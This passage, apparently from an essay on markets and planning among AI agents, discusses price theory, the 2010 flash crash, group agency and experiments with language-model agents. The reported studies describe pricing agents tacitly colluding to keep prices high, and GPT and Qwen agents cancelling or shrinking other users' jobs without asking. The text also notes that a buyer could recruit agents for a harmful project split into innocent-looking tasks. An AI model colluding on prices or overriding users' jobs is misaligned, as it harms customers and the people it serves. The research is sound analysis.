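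Shared weights also affect the choice between prices and orders in Weitzman's model. Suppose ten agents each make a tenth of the earlier test data, which loses $4 of value per extra batch, at the same total cost as before. If the planner's errors about their costs are independent, one agent's shortfall tends to offset another's surplus, so total output varies much less and a price does 30 cents better than fixed orders. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the agents cut back together and the price does $1.32 worse. In this example, prices do better only if the correlation is below about 0.17.

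Copies of one model that do the same kind of task will often find the same things difficult, so their costs could well be strongly correlated. Prices are better suited to agents built on different models, or to copies that do unrelated work.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A planner that reads logs can collect only knowledge that some agent already has. Economists of the Austrian school, which included Mises and Hayek, argue that trade also creates knowledge nobody had before. In the article that Marginal Revolution quotes, entrepreneurs discover prices by testing their ideas about what consumers will want. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* adds that profits provide feedback, which can lead to further discoveries. On this view, even a planner with access to every log would not know what people will pay for a product nobody has tried to sell.

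Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* goes further and argues that AI agents can't make such discoveries at all. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent each have a fixed description of what they want, so their deal reveals only what the descriptions already implied. The article concludes that trade between AI agents is closer to central planning than to a market.

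That conclusion is too strong. A result can follow from what several agents privately know without any of them knowing it. In the earlier example of three agents sharing computing capacity, their needs determined the price of 5, but the exchange had to find it by trial and error. Agents also learn what they need as they work, for example when a test fails. And a company can instruct its agents to try selling new products and keep selling the ones that make money.

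The article's evidence comes from online advertising, where software has long done both the buying and the selling. It reports that fraud, such as bots that imitate human viewers, takes between 20% and 30% of spending. This is a good example of sellers exploiting a buyer's fixed measure of success. But agents could do the same to an orchestrator that ranks them by a score, so the example favours neither markets nor planners.

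The Austrian argument is most convincing for new products. Suppose a company's agents have an idea for a translation tool. They can estimate what it would cost to build, but they won't know whether customers will pay $5 a month until they try selling it at that price. A planner can run that trial, as Cottrell and Cockshott argued, but it still needs real buyers and a price. The argument is much weaker for fixing a bug when a test can check the result and the company already knows it wants the bug fixed.

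Knowledge Problem predicts that the main difficulty in delegating to AI agents will be learning and stating what people want, and that carrying out the trades will be easier. A central planner has the same difficulty. If users haven't told anyone that they prefer a slow answer to a wrong one, neither their own agents nor a planner can take that preference into account.

### Whether cheaper transactions shrink firms

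If firms exist because using prices is costly, AI agents that make it cheap might shrink them. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could, at very little cost, do the tasks Coase had in mind, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep them. They predict "significant shifts" in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but don't say that firms will generally become smaller. Blockworks, a financial newsletter, goes further in its account of their work, saying that much of what firms do will no longer need to happen inside them.

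Coase observed in a 1937 footnote that most inventions change both the cost of using prices and the cost of organising work inside a firm. The telephone, for example, would make firms smaller only if it reduced the cost of using prices by more than the cost of organising work inside a firm.

Suppose a firm would spend $10 to find and contract an outside supplier for a job, or $8 to organise the job internally, so it does the work itself. If AI cuts the outside cost to $1 and the internal cost to $1.60, the firm switches to the supplier. If the outside cost falls to $1 but the internal cost falls to 40 cents, the firm keeps the work, even though using a supplier costs a tenth of what it did to arrange.

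The costs of using markets and of central planning are both likely to fall, because the same abilities help with each. An agent that can compare suppliers' offers can also compare departments' reports, and one that can check whether a supplier has kept a contract can also check whether a department has followed a plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect planners to gain more, and they predict bigger firms and more concentrated industries.

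Earlier information technology helped some companies buy more from outside suppliers and may have helped large companies grow. According to Blockworks, websites and email made it easier for Apple, Dell and Nike to rely on outside suppliers. Meanwhile, the share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017, according to figures cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, though computers were only one of several possible causes. The two cases suggest that AI will affect firms differently by industry, and that a large company may direct its shops more closely while buying more of its goods from others.

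Transactions that take little effort can also overwhelm a market, as the flood of requests to contractors did in Krishnan and Imas's simulation. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem with job applications and expect platforms to respond with fees or limits. A company can avoid it among its own agents by telling them which requests to send.

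## Crashes, herding and collusion among trading agents

Prices can coordinate agents because many agents react to the same price, but this can also lead them all to make the same mistake at once. A falling price can lead trading programs to sell, and their sales push it down further. Agents built on similar models can make the same choice at the same moment, even without a price to react to. Sellers that watch one another's prices can learn to keep them high without exchanging messages.

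### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their joint findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects them. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

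At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the same firm had earlier made a sale at least this large over five hours, partly by hand. This time the selling took about 20 minutes. Investors were already worried about European government debt that day.

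| Time (p.m., Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. Waiting buy orders for the E-mini have already shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, which have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini falls another 1.7%, and waiting buy orders shrink to $58 million. |
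| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling, in a rising market. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier level. |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly and hold little at any time. In the worst seconds of the crash, they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The fund manager's program counted this as volume and sold faster. If 10,000 contracts each change hands once in a minute, the program aims to sell 900 in the next. If each changes hands twice, volume doubles and the target rises to 1,800, even though no additional investor wants to hold the contracts.

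The crash could happen without any of the fast programs malfunctioning. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had earlier in the week. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund manager wanted to sell. Testing each program separately under normal conditions would probably not have revealed the danger.

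The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems shut down automatically when they detected extreme price moves, and some traders stopped bidding. That was a reasonable precaution for each firm, but it left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

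People still dispute how much of the blame belongs to the fund manager. One market-data company argued that the fund manager's program never sold at the prices buyers were already offering, but later researchers found that half of its orders did. US authorities also accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with illegal orders meant to mislead other traders.

### Price wars between language models

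In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) created a slower crash with language models. Five firms, each run by a model, sold the same good for 365 simulated days. Every day, each firm saw some of its rivals' latest prices, set its own price and decided how much stock to buy. Each firm paid $1 per unit of stock and $2 a day in overheads. The customers were simple programs that compared a few firms chosen at random and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of money left the market for good.

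Each firm's price affects what its rivals charge the next day, which creates feedback. A firm that cuts its price wins customers, its rivals cut theirs to win them back, and prices can fall below cost. A firm that sells 10 units a day at $0.80 loses $4 a day after overheads, so its starting cash of $500 lasts about four months.

Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times, so 15 firms took part in each. When customers compared three firms, 13 of the 15 Gemini 3 Flash firms went bankrupt, as did 10 of the 15 GPT 5.4 firms. The survivors then charged about three and a half times the unit cost. None of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms failed, and they charged about twice the unit cost. With only three runs per setting, the exact bankruptcy rates are uncertain, but the gap between Claude and the other two models is large.

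Telling firms to keep their prices above cost, whatever their rivals did, helped only in some settings. When customers looked at a single firm, giving this instruction to three of the five firms kept bankruptcies at 20% or less with every model. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed even if every firm had the instruction. Karten and colleagues conclude that better-informed customers can make a market less stable, because a small price cut then attracts more of them. They also trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on simulated markets, and it outscored the larger models on their combined measure of stability, resistance to fraud, welfare and profit.

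### Agents that make the same choice

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested whether language models could share a fixed supply without prices or messages. In one set-up, four agents each decided every round whether to request one of two available units. An agent scored a point if it requested a unit and there were enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and there were too few. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents knew the capacity and could see how many had made requests in recent rounds.

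If each of the four agents flips a fair coin to decide whether to make a request, three or four of them make one in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, so the system is overloaded 31.25% of the time. Small models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5%.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning among the agents. If all four read the same history and draw the same conclusion, they all make a request or all hold back. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models also made too many requests. Every overload takes at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means an average of at least about 2.2 requests per round for two units. The comparison between large and small models is weak, because the 43 runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities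 and in how much randomness the researchers added.

Those personalities had a large effect. With three agents and one unit, optimistic agents overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, agents told to follow trends in 81%, and cautious agents in 25%. The cautious agents' rate is about the same as if each agent requested with probability one third. That benchmark is harsh because, under these scoring rules, an agent whose rivals request a third of the time does best by always requesting. If all three agents request with the same probability, that probability must be one half for none of them to gain by changing it alone, and the system then overloads in 50% of rounds. Part of the overload therefore comes from the incentives rather than the models.

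Similar agents can also leave capacity unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. With each of the five models tested, groups left some capacity idle, even after seeing the same record of past successes. They did better when each agent also received its own random number, which gave otherwise identical agents a reason to choose differently. For two of the models, results were much worse when all nine agents received the same number, although the agents chose each service about as often overall.

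People can spread out more than AI agents when given the same information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the agents reacted to a shared warning similarly to one another, while people differed in how strongly they tended to avoid a road. In one mixed group, the agents' travel times averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports experiments for which Qian published predictions and decision rules in advance. In one, 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One position gave a fixed bonus, a separate reward was highest at another, and the copies also got a small reward for being near one another. They bunched together in all 72 runs, but the reward for being close makes this weak evidence of herding.

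The copies moved suddenly once the incentives changed enough. In one setting the bonus was 6 and the highest reward was 8.4, and in seven of eight runs the copies settled at or near the highest reward. Raising the bonus to 6.5 did not draw them away, but cutting the highest reward to 2.4 made all 20 copies choose the bonus in all eight runs. An operator that makes a small price change and sees no response could therefore easily make the next one too large.

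### What a price would have to correct

Neither Mori and Johnson's experiment nor Qian's experiment with positions had prices. In Qian's, crowding slightly raised the agents' payments. A price that rises with demand gives some agents a reason to go elsewhere, but only if the agents differ.

Suppose four identical agents compete for two units, and each values a unit at $1. At 99 cents all four try to buy, and at $1.01 none does. Adjusting the price in smaller steps fixed the overshooting in the earlier computing example, but it doesn't help here. An auction solves the problem because it sells exactly two units and breaks the tie at random, so it doesn't rely on the price to limit how many agents buy.

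*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) also studied agents without prices, each serving a different user. In one environment, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

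The agents had bigger problems than moving in step. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. No agent took charge of setting priorities among the jobs. A price per token could help with this, because an agent would drop any job worth less than the tokens it needed, but the agents would still need budgets and would still have to act.

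Other remedies also worked in a second environment, where four agents competed to get their code merged before a deadline. Telling them the release manager's order of priority and adding an agent to lead them raised the result from about 80% of the best possible value to 97%, slightly above the single agent's result.

Prices are poorly suited to a third environment, in which agents had to fit urgent patients into a full clinic calendar. The agents often offered these patients a later appointment instead of moving a routine booking. Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. Charging for urgent appointments would have favoured patients with more money, and it might not have led the agents to move routine bookings more often.

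Qian's other experiment did have prices, in the form of betting odds. Agents bet on an uncertain outcome, and the winners shared the pool in proportion to their bets. Three agents received the same clue, but their chances of seeing it wrongly were 0%, 10% and 25%. After 40 rounds, the best-informed agent held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs.

The odds then reflected one agent's beliefs almost entirely. This does little harm if that agent knows more than the others about everything, but in Hayek's economy each person knows something the others don't. An agent that goes bankrupt on one question can no longer contribute what it knows about the next. Luck also mattered, because agents tended to stake everything and one unlucky bet could ruin them. Two agents with identical information sometimes ended up with very different amounts of money. Limiting the size of bets would probably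 keep more agents in such a market.

### How sellers learn to keep prices high

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, which can be profitable for them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) runs its experiments in a market where four firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the others' current prices, all end up charging about $1.33 and earning 8 cents each per round. They would each earn 20 cents if all charged $2.05.

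A firm that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others stay at $2.05 earns 34 cents, 14 cents more than if it had stayed at $2.05 too. If the others then cut to $1.33 and it follows, every firm's profit falls to 8 cents. Two such rounds cost the firm 24 cents, more than it gained. Each firm therefore does better keeping the high price if it expects a cut to start a price war lasting at least two rounds and cares enough about future profits. The firms don't have to send messages, because they can see from the prices who has cut and how the others reacted.

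Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs can learn to collude. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices in the previous round. The program usually chooses the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. When a trial price cut leads to several poor rounds, the estimate for cutting falls. Their programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, punish a rival's price cut and then return to the high price.

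*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that these programs often needed long training and that competitors might be able to exploit them. Fish and colleagues (2024) found that language models avoid the long training. They put GPT-4 agents in a similar market with two sellers and told them to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention coordination, but the agents soon charged more than the competitive price. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how far prices rose above that level, and the agents often wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid price wars.

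In later experiments, the outcome depended heavily on the model. Lee tested the cheapest models from four companies with little or no reasoning. He measured collusion as the share of the possible gain over competitive profits that the firms captured. In markets where all four firms used the same model, Claude firms captured 79%, Gemini firms 72% and DeepSeek firms 24%. GPT firms captured none, but their customers didn't benefit, because the firms' prices drifted so high that sales and profits were hurt.

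In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in other ways, using agents based mainly on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents aimed for long-run profit, while impatient ones aimed mostly for profit in the current round.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
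| One agent with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different model sizes | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The way a company uses a model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of an identical product, where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Agents that set a new price every round after reading both sellers' full price history could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing plan less often moved towards competitive prices.

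A seller that sees every rival's price immediately can punish a price cut immediately, which makes cutting prices less attractive. This complicates Hayek's argument, since in his tin example everyone benefits when prices spread quickly and widely. A market operator may therefore want buyers to see all current prices while sellers see less.

### How far the collusion results carry over

The laboratory markets are simple, with two to five sellers, steady demand and no new competitors. In a real market, high profits attract new sellers, and Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that a fifth seller can remove most of the price increase.

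Researchers also disagree about whether the early Q-learning programs colluded. Some argue that the programs stopped experimenting before finding that a lower price would earn more profit. Other common learning methods usually reach competitive prices, but slowly. Bichler and colleagues found that programs which learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to get there. If a shop changed its prices once an hour, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 11 years. Language models adapt much faster, which makes their behaviour more relevant to real shops.

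In Agent Bazaar, firms did the opposite of colluding and set prices below cost. Part of the reason may be that its customers bought from the cheapest firm they saw. Lee's customers also cared about differences between products, so a price cut attracted fewer of them. This can't be the full explanation, because Bichler and colleagues also found high prices in a market where the cheapest seller won every customer. Agent Bazaar also had five firms, which had running costs and could go bankrupt. Models from the same AI companies can fall into a price war in one market and avoid one in another, so an operator has to test the particular market it plans to run.

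Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose when both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits with tacit collusion, although petrol stations have few nearby rivals and display their prices publicly.

When a company owns both the buyers and the sellers, any overcharge from collusion among its selling agents stays within the company, but the company still loses useful work. If a processor costs 10 cents an hour to run but the selling agents charge 50 cents, a one-hour job worth 30 cents won't run even when the processor is idle.

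### Trading halts

The simplest remedy for a crash is to stop trading. During the five-second pause in the flash crash, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held an auction to find a reopening price. The E-mini stabilised almost immediately, although we can't tell from one case how much of that was due to the pause. Regulators later introduced a five-minute trading halt for any large company's shares if their price moved 10% within five minutes.

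It is difficult to decide how far prices should fall before trading halts. The Dow Jones index fell 9.16% below the previous day's close, which the SEC said was not enough to trigger the market-wide halt. A more sensitive trigger would also interrupt trading when prices move for good reasons.

Halts also have to cover every place where trading can continue. According to CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, the New York Stock Exchange switched some shares to a slower form of trading during the crash, but their prices kept falling as orders moved to other exchanges. One of these shares, Accenture, traded at one cent. AI agents with access to several marketplaces could get around a halt the same way.

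A five-second trading halt was enough for trading programs in 2010, but it would be too short for some language-model agents, such as TradingAgents, which takes about four minutes per decision. A five-minute halt would give it time to decide, but 1,000 agents waiting to buy computing capacity would together lose about 83 hours of working time.

### Auctions at fixed intervals

An exchange can build short pauses into ordinary trading. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval and match them at a single price.

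Interval auctions were proposed mainly to curb the race for speed. In continuous trading, when news raises the value of a share, the fastest program can buy from slower traders before they withdraw their outdated offers. Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of this in the E-mini, where prices tended to rise just after high-frequency traders bought. In an interval auction, a program that reacts a thousandth of a second sooner rarely gains anything, because the exchange treats all orders within the interval as simultaneous.

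An order that arrives at a random moment waits, on average, half the interval between auctions. If auctions run every tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, which hardly matters to an agent that takes minutes to decide. But intervals this short would not give slow agents time to respond to the last price. If auctions run every four minutes, the average wait is two minutes, and a job that needs ten separate auctions in sequence takes about 20 minutes longer.

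Interval auctions can bring more buyers and sellers together at the same moment, but a program that sells regardless of price can still cause a crash when nobody wants to buy. The auctions also don't prevent collusion. Lee's firms set their prices simultaneously in rounds, and many still kept prices high.

### Diversity among models

Using different models adds no waiting time in itself, but it doesn't reliably reduce collusion. In Lee's experiments, markets with a mix of models were on average no less collusive than single-model markets. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini, which set the highest opening prices, made markets more collusive, while adding Claude made them less so.

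Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that differences in goals, information and learning method matter more than differences in model size. With two sizes of the same model, the larger one tended to lead and the smaller one to follow, so prices ended up almost as high as with identical agents, though it took longer. Variety can also slow a market down. In Lee's experiments, two GPT firms out of four were enough to keep prices from settling.

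Diversity can even increase overload. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents with very small language models compete for a shared resource. Giving the agents different models and letting them learn made overload more common when the resource could serve fewer than half of them, and less common when it could serve more. But the agents that did best under scarcity requested the resource at random, with a probability that the experimenter had matched to the capacity, so they were not really reasoning agents. The other agents didn't know the capacity.

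This suggests that a company may not need different models to stop its agents from crowding together. It can give each copy its own random number, as in the experiment with nine agents, which takes almost no extra time. The randomness has to affect the decision. Mori and Johnson found that reversing an agent's final choice 15% of the time kept decisions more varied than relying on randomness in the words the model generates.

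## Whether a market of AI agents decides or acts as a group

Many separate choices in a market can produce an outcome for the whole group that nobody chose, such as the flash crash, or which six of ten agents win a processor at auction. People often describe such outcomes as decisions, as when they say that the market rejected a product. If that is literally true, coordination by price is a form of collective decision, and a market of AI agents could have aims that none of its members has.

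### What makes a group an agent

A group agent is a group that itself holds aims and beliefs and acts on them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that companies, governments and churches are agents of this kind. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that any agent has to meet:

- It has beliefs, meaning some internal picture of the world as it is.
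- It has goals, meaning some preference about how the world should be.
- It can act on its surroundings, using its beliefs to pursue its goals.

His example is a person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there to get it. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit consider the three conditions jointly sufficient, so a group doesn't also need to be conscious.

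A company can meet all three conditions. Its reports describe the state of the business, its board adopts a goal, and its managers act on both. An open marketplace of AI agents meets the first condition at best. Its prices resemble beliefs because they reflect how scarce things are, but nothing in the marketplace represents how things ought to be. No participant aims for the price that clears the market, since buyers want cheaper searches and sellers want more expensive ones.

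List also separates group agents from people who merely act together. Workers on strike and villagers who build something together remain individual agents, even if they share an intention. But a group whose members disagree can still be an agent, as a company is when its managers quarrel. Competition among AI agents therefore doesn't settle whether their market is a group agent.

He believes in group agents because social scientists can't explain how some groups behave without treating them as agents. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its pursuit of profit, and scholars of international relations explain states in a similar way. But to explain why processor time has become more expensive, an economist needs only the supply and what each agent would pay, and saying that the market wanted a higher price adds nothing to the explanation.

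### Order that nobody designed

In 1978 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described how a pattern can look planned when nobody planned it. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) summarises her idea of an invisible-hand explanation as one that shows how people's separate actions add up to a pattern they neither foresaw nor intended.

Her main example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Thirty-five black and 35 white people live in a random order along a row of 70 houses. Each person wants their own colour not to be in the minority among the nine houses that include their own and the four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest spot that meets this wish. After two rounds of moves everyone is satisfied, and the row consists of six segregated clusters.

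Curren objects that the explanation doesn't require ignorance. A trader may correctly foresee the price of beets, or even try to change it, and still have no effect on it. He proposes that a pattern counts as undesigned unless some person or group foresees it, tries to bring it about and has the power to do so. This version suits AI agents better, because some of them may forecast prices well. It also excludes some markets, because a buyer rich enough to produce the result it wants meets all three conditions.

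Ullmann-Margalit described a second kind of explanation, in which arrangements survive because they serve some function well. *Economy of Minds* resembles this, because it removes bankrupt agents and copies rich ones. Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, argues that conservatives who cite the invisible hand against social planners confuse the two kinds. Schelling's model, for example, explains how segregation arises without showing that it benefits anyone. In *Economy of Minds*, an agent's survival shows that it earned rewards, and the designers chose what to reward.

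Hayek drew a related distinction in the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976). He used "economy" only for a household, farm or company, which allocates its means among ranked ends according to one plan. He coined the word "catallaxy" for the order that arises when many such economies trade, from a Greek verb that means both to exchange and to turn an enemy into a friend. A catallaxy has no ranking of ends, and he described it as "means-connected and not ends-connected".

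Hayek pointed out that a market can't ensure that more important needs are met before less important ones, because it has no common scale for comparing them. He also noted that people in a market contribute to ends they would disapprove of if they knew about them. An AI agent that would refuse to write a fraudulent advertisement may still unknowingly sell a translation or picture that is used in one.

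By Hayek's definitions, a company's internal market for processor time is an economy, because every budget in it serves the company's plan. The buyers and sellers who use the x402 payment protocol form a catallaxy, because each follows their own plan, though both markets could use the same auction software.

### The case for treating some markets as agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding test, which List also discusses. Under this test, a thing is an agent if people can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals.

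Some markets do well on this test. Kelly and his co-authors proved that as internet senders adjust their rates, a single quantity keeps rising until it reaches its maximum. An observer could predict the final rates by assuming that the network's goal is to maximise that quantity. This method would still work after a cable failed, because the senders would settle on the rates that maximise the quantity within the remaining capacity. Scarf's economy fails the test because its prices cycle forever and never approach anything an observer could treat as a goal.

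Where a market does seem to have a goal, the goal depends on the budgets. In the earlier example, three agents spent 10, 20 and 30 on 12 units of computing capacity and received 2, 4 and 6 units. This division maximises

10 log x₁ + 20 log x₂ + 30 log x₃,

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the agents' shares. Suppose the company now gives the first agent 40 to spend. The price rises from 5 to 7.5, the agents receive about 5.3, 2.7 and 4 units, and the first agent's weight in the sum is 40 instead of 10. The market moves to the new goal without resistance. An operator can therefore treat the market as goal-directed to predict how it will respond to a failed cable, but has to look at the budgets to find out what the goal is.

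The Hayek machine is a better candidate for a group agent. Its bids estimate how much reward will follow from a state, so they work like beliefs, and the reward supplies a goal. Only one program acts on the problem at a time, so the whole economy carries out a single sequence of actions. The machine plausibly meets all three of List's conditions, although no program in it represents the whole task. Its reward comes from outside, but so does the reward of any AI that learns by reinforcement. The crucial difference from an open marketplace is that the money for every trade ultimately comes from one reward.

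### Decisions that come before the trading

Trading can't settle everything in a market, because some choices have to come first.

| Decision | In a company's internal market | In an open marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the money | The company | Governments, banks and firms that issue tokens |
| Who sets starting budgets | The company | Each agent's owner, within its means |
| Who defines what agents may sell | The company | Lawmakers and the marketplace's operator |
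| Who pays the final reward | The company or its customers | Many separate customers |

These choices can change the outcome even if every agent keeps the same preferences. When three agents each needed a different pair of items, no set of prices for individual items gave the best result, but a price of $11 per pair did, so whoever decided to sell pairs in effect decided which agent could go ahead.

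When agents have a currency that only they use, whoever sets its exchange rate gains a further means of control. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that owners could exchange this currency for ordinary money to secure a budget for computing or for actions in the real world. The rate would then influence how much of the world's computing the agents can buy and how much they can do outside their own market.

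In the left-hand column, one organisation makes nearly all the decisions, and prices only help to carry them out. In the right-hand column, many parties make the decisions, and no single decision produces the result. A customer rich enough to pay for most of what the agents do can change that.

### One buyer and 10,000 agents

Suppose 10,000 AI agents with different owners work for many small customers. After computing costs, their hourly earnings are spread evenly between $0.50 and $1.50. A buyer then offers 12 cents for each translation of an old court judgment, and every agent can translate ten an hour at no extra computing cost. That comes to $1.20 an hour, so the 7,000 agents that earn less than this switch to translating.

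| Pay per document | Agents that switch | Time for a million documents | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | 1,000 | 100 hours | $60,000 |
| 12 cents | 7,000 | 14.3 hours | $120,000 |
| 15 cents | 10,000 | 10 hours | $150,000 |

The buyer gives no orders and doesn't need to know the agents' names. The agents don't vote and may not know what the translations are for. They may also buy scanning or legal terminology from agents that have never heard of the buyer. Thousands of agents act together, but only the buyer decides on the common purpose. The result isn't the work of an invisible hand by Curren's test, because the buyer foresees it, wants it and can pay for it. The mission economies described earlier would use the same method for public goals.

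In practice the buyer would probably have to pay more, because the agents' old customers would raise their offers to win them back. A reward also works only for results that the buyer can specify and check, and it can't easily make ten agents act in the same minute. But within those limits, a buyer could recruit agents for a harmful project in the same way as for a harmless one, particularly if the buyer split the work into tasks that looked innocent.

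### Prices as verdicts

Some markets exist to produce a judgement. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 70 cents suggests a probability of about 70%, because a trader who believed it was 80% could expect to gain 10 cents by buying each contract. The price is only a forecast, so somebody still has to decide what to do about it.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such prices to choose policies. Voters would choose a measure of success, and traders would bet on how each policy would affect it. Suppose a company measures success by profit and is deciding whether to open an office in Spain. One contract pays $1 for every million dollars of next year's profit if the company opens the office, and another pays at the same rate if it doesn't. After deciding, the company cancels all trades in the contract whose condition wasn't met.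 If the contracts trade at $12 and $10, the traders expect $2 million more profit with the office, so the company opens it.

An organisation run this way would come closer to List's conditions than an ordinary market does. The prices serve as its beliefs, the vote sets its goal, and it acts on both by following the rule of choosing the option with the higher price. It makes a collective decision by price, but only because people have chosen the goal and agreed in advance to obey the result.

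The rule also gives traders a reason to manipulate the prices. A builder that would earn $5 million from the new office could afford to lose $1 million pushing up the first price. Other traders can profit by betting against the builder, but only if they have enough money. In Qian's betting experiment, a single agent ended up with almost all the money. The prices can also mislead if managers can overrule them. If traders think the managers will open the office only after a good year, they will bid up the first contract even if the office adds nothing.

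*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler scheme to answer questions with language models. One copy of a model acts as the market maker and estimates the probability that a claim is true, giving its reasons. Another copy, the trader, writes the argument it predicts will shift that estimate most, and the market maker then revises the estimate. The exchange ends after ten estimates, or once the last three are within 0.2 of one another.

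Qwen models had the largest average gain in accuracy of any model family, 10 percentage points on questions about justice. GPT models lost one point on the same questions. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of 16 models and five question sets. Mid-sized models gained the most, which Gho and colleagues attribute to their being able to follow the arguments while still being uncertain enough to benefit.

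The scheme has little in common with a market. Nobody stakes money, and the only trader's task is to move the estimate, whether or not that brings it closer to the truth. The gain is also measured against the market maker's first answer, so some of it may come from thinking again with more text to read. Gho and colleagues do report accuracy up to 8% higher than in debates between models.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) controls more carefully for what the agents know. It tests Claude Opus 4.6 in five arrangements, with the same tools and prompt template in each, on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two arrangements differed significantly in accuracy. The paper also cites a finding that twelve language models together forecast about as well as a crowd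 of 925 people. Averaging the members' estimates already gives a group forecast, so a market has to do better than the average to be worth using.

### The risks of many AI systems and of one

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected very capable AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task. Much of the concern about advanced AI instead assumes a single powerful system with its own goals, and he objected that this assumption comes from an idealised model of a human decision-maker. In a later reassessment, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that the services model fits present-day AI quite well, although language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated.

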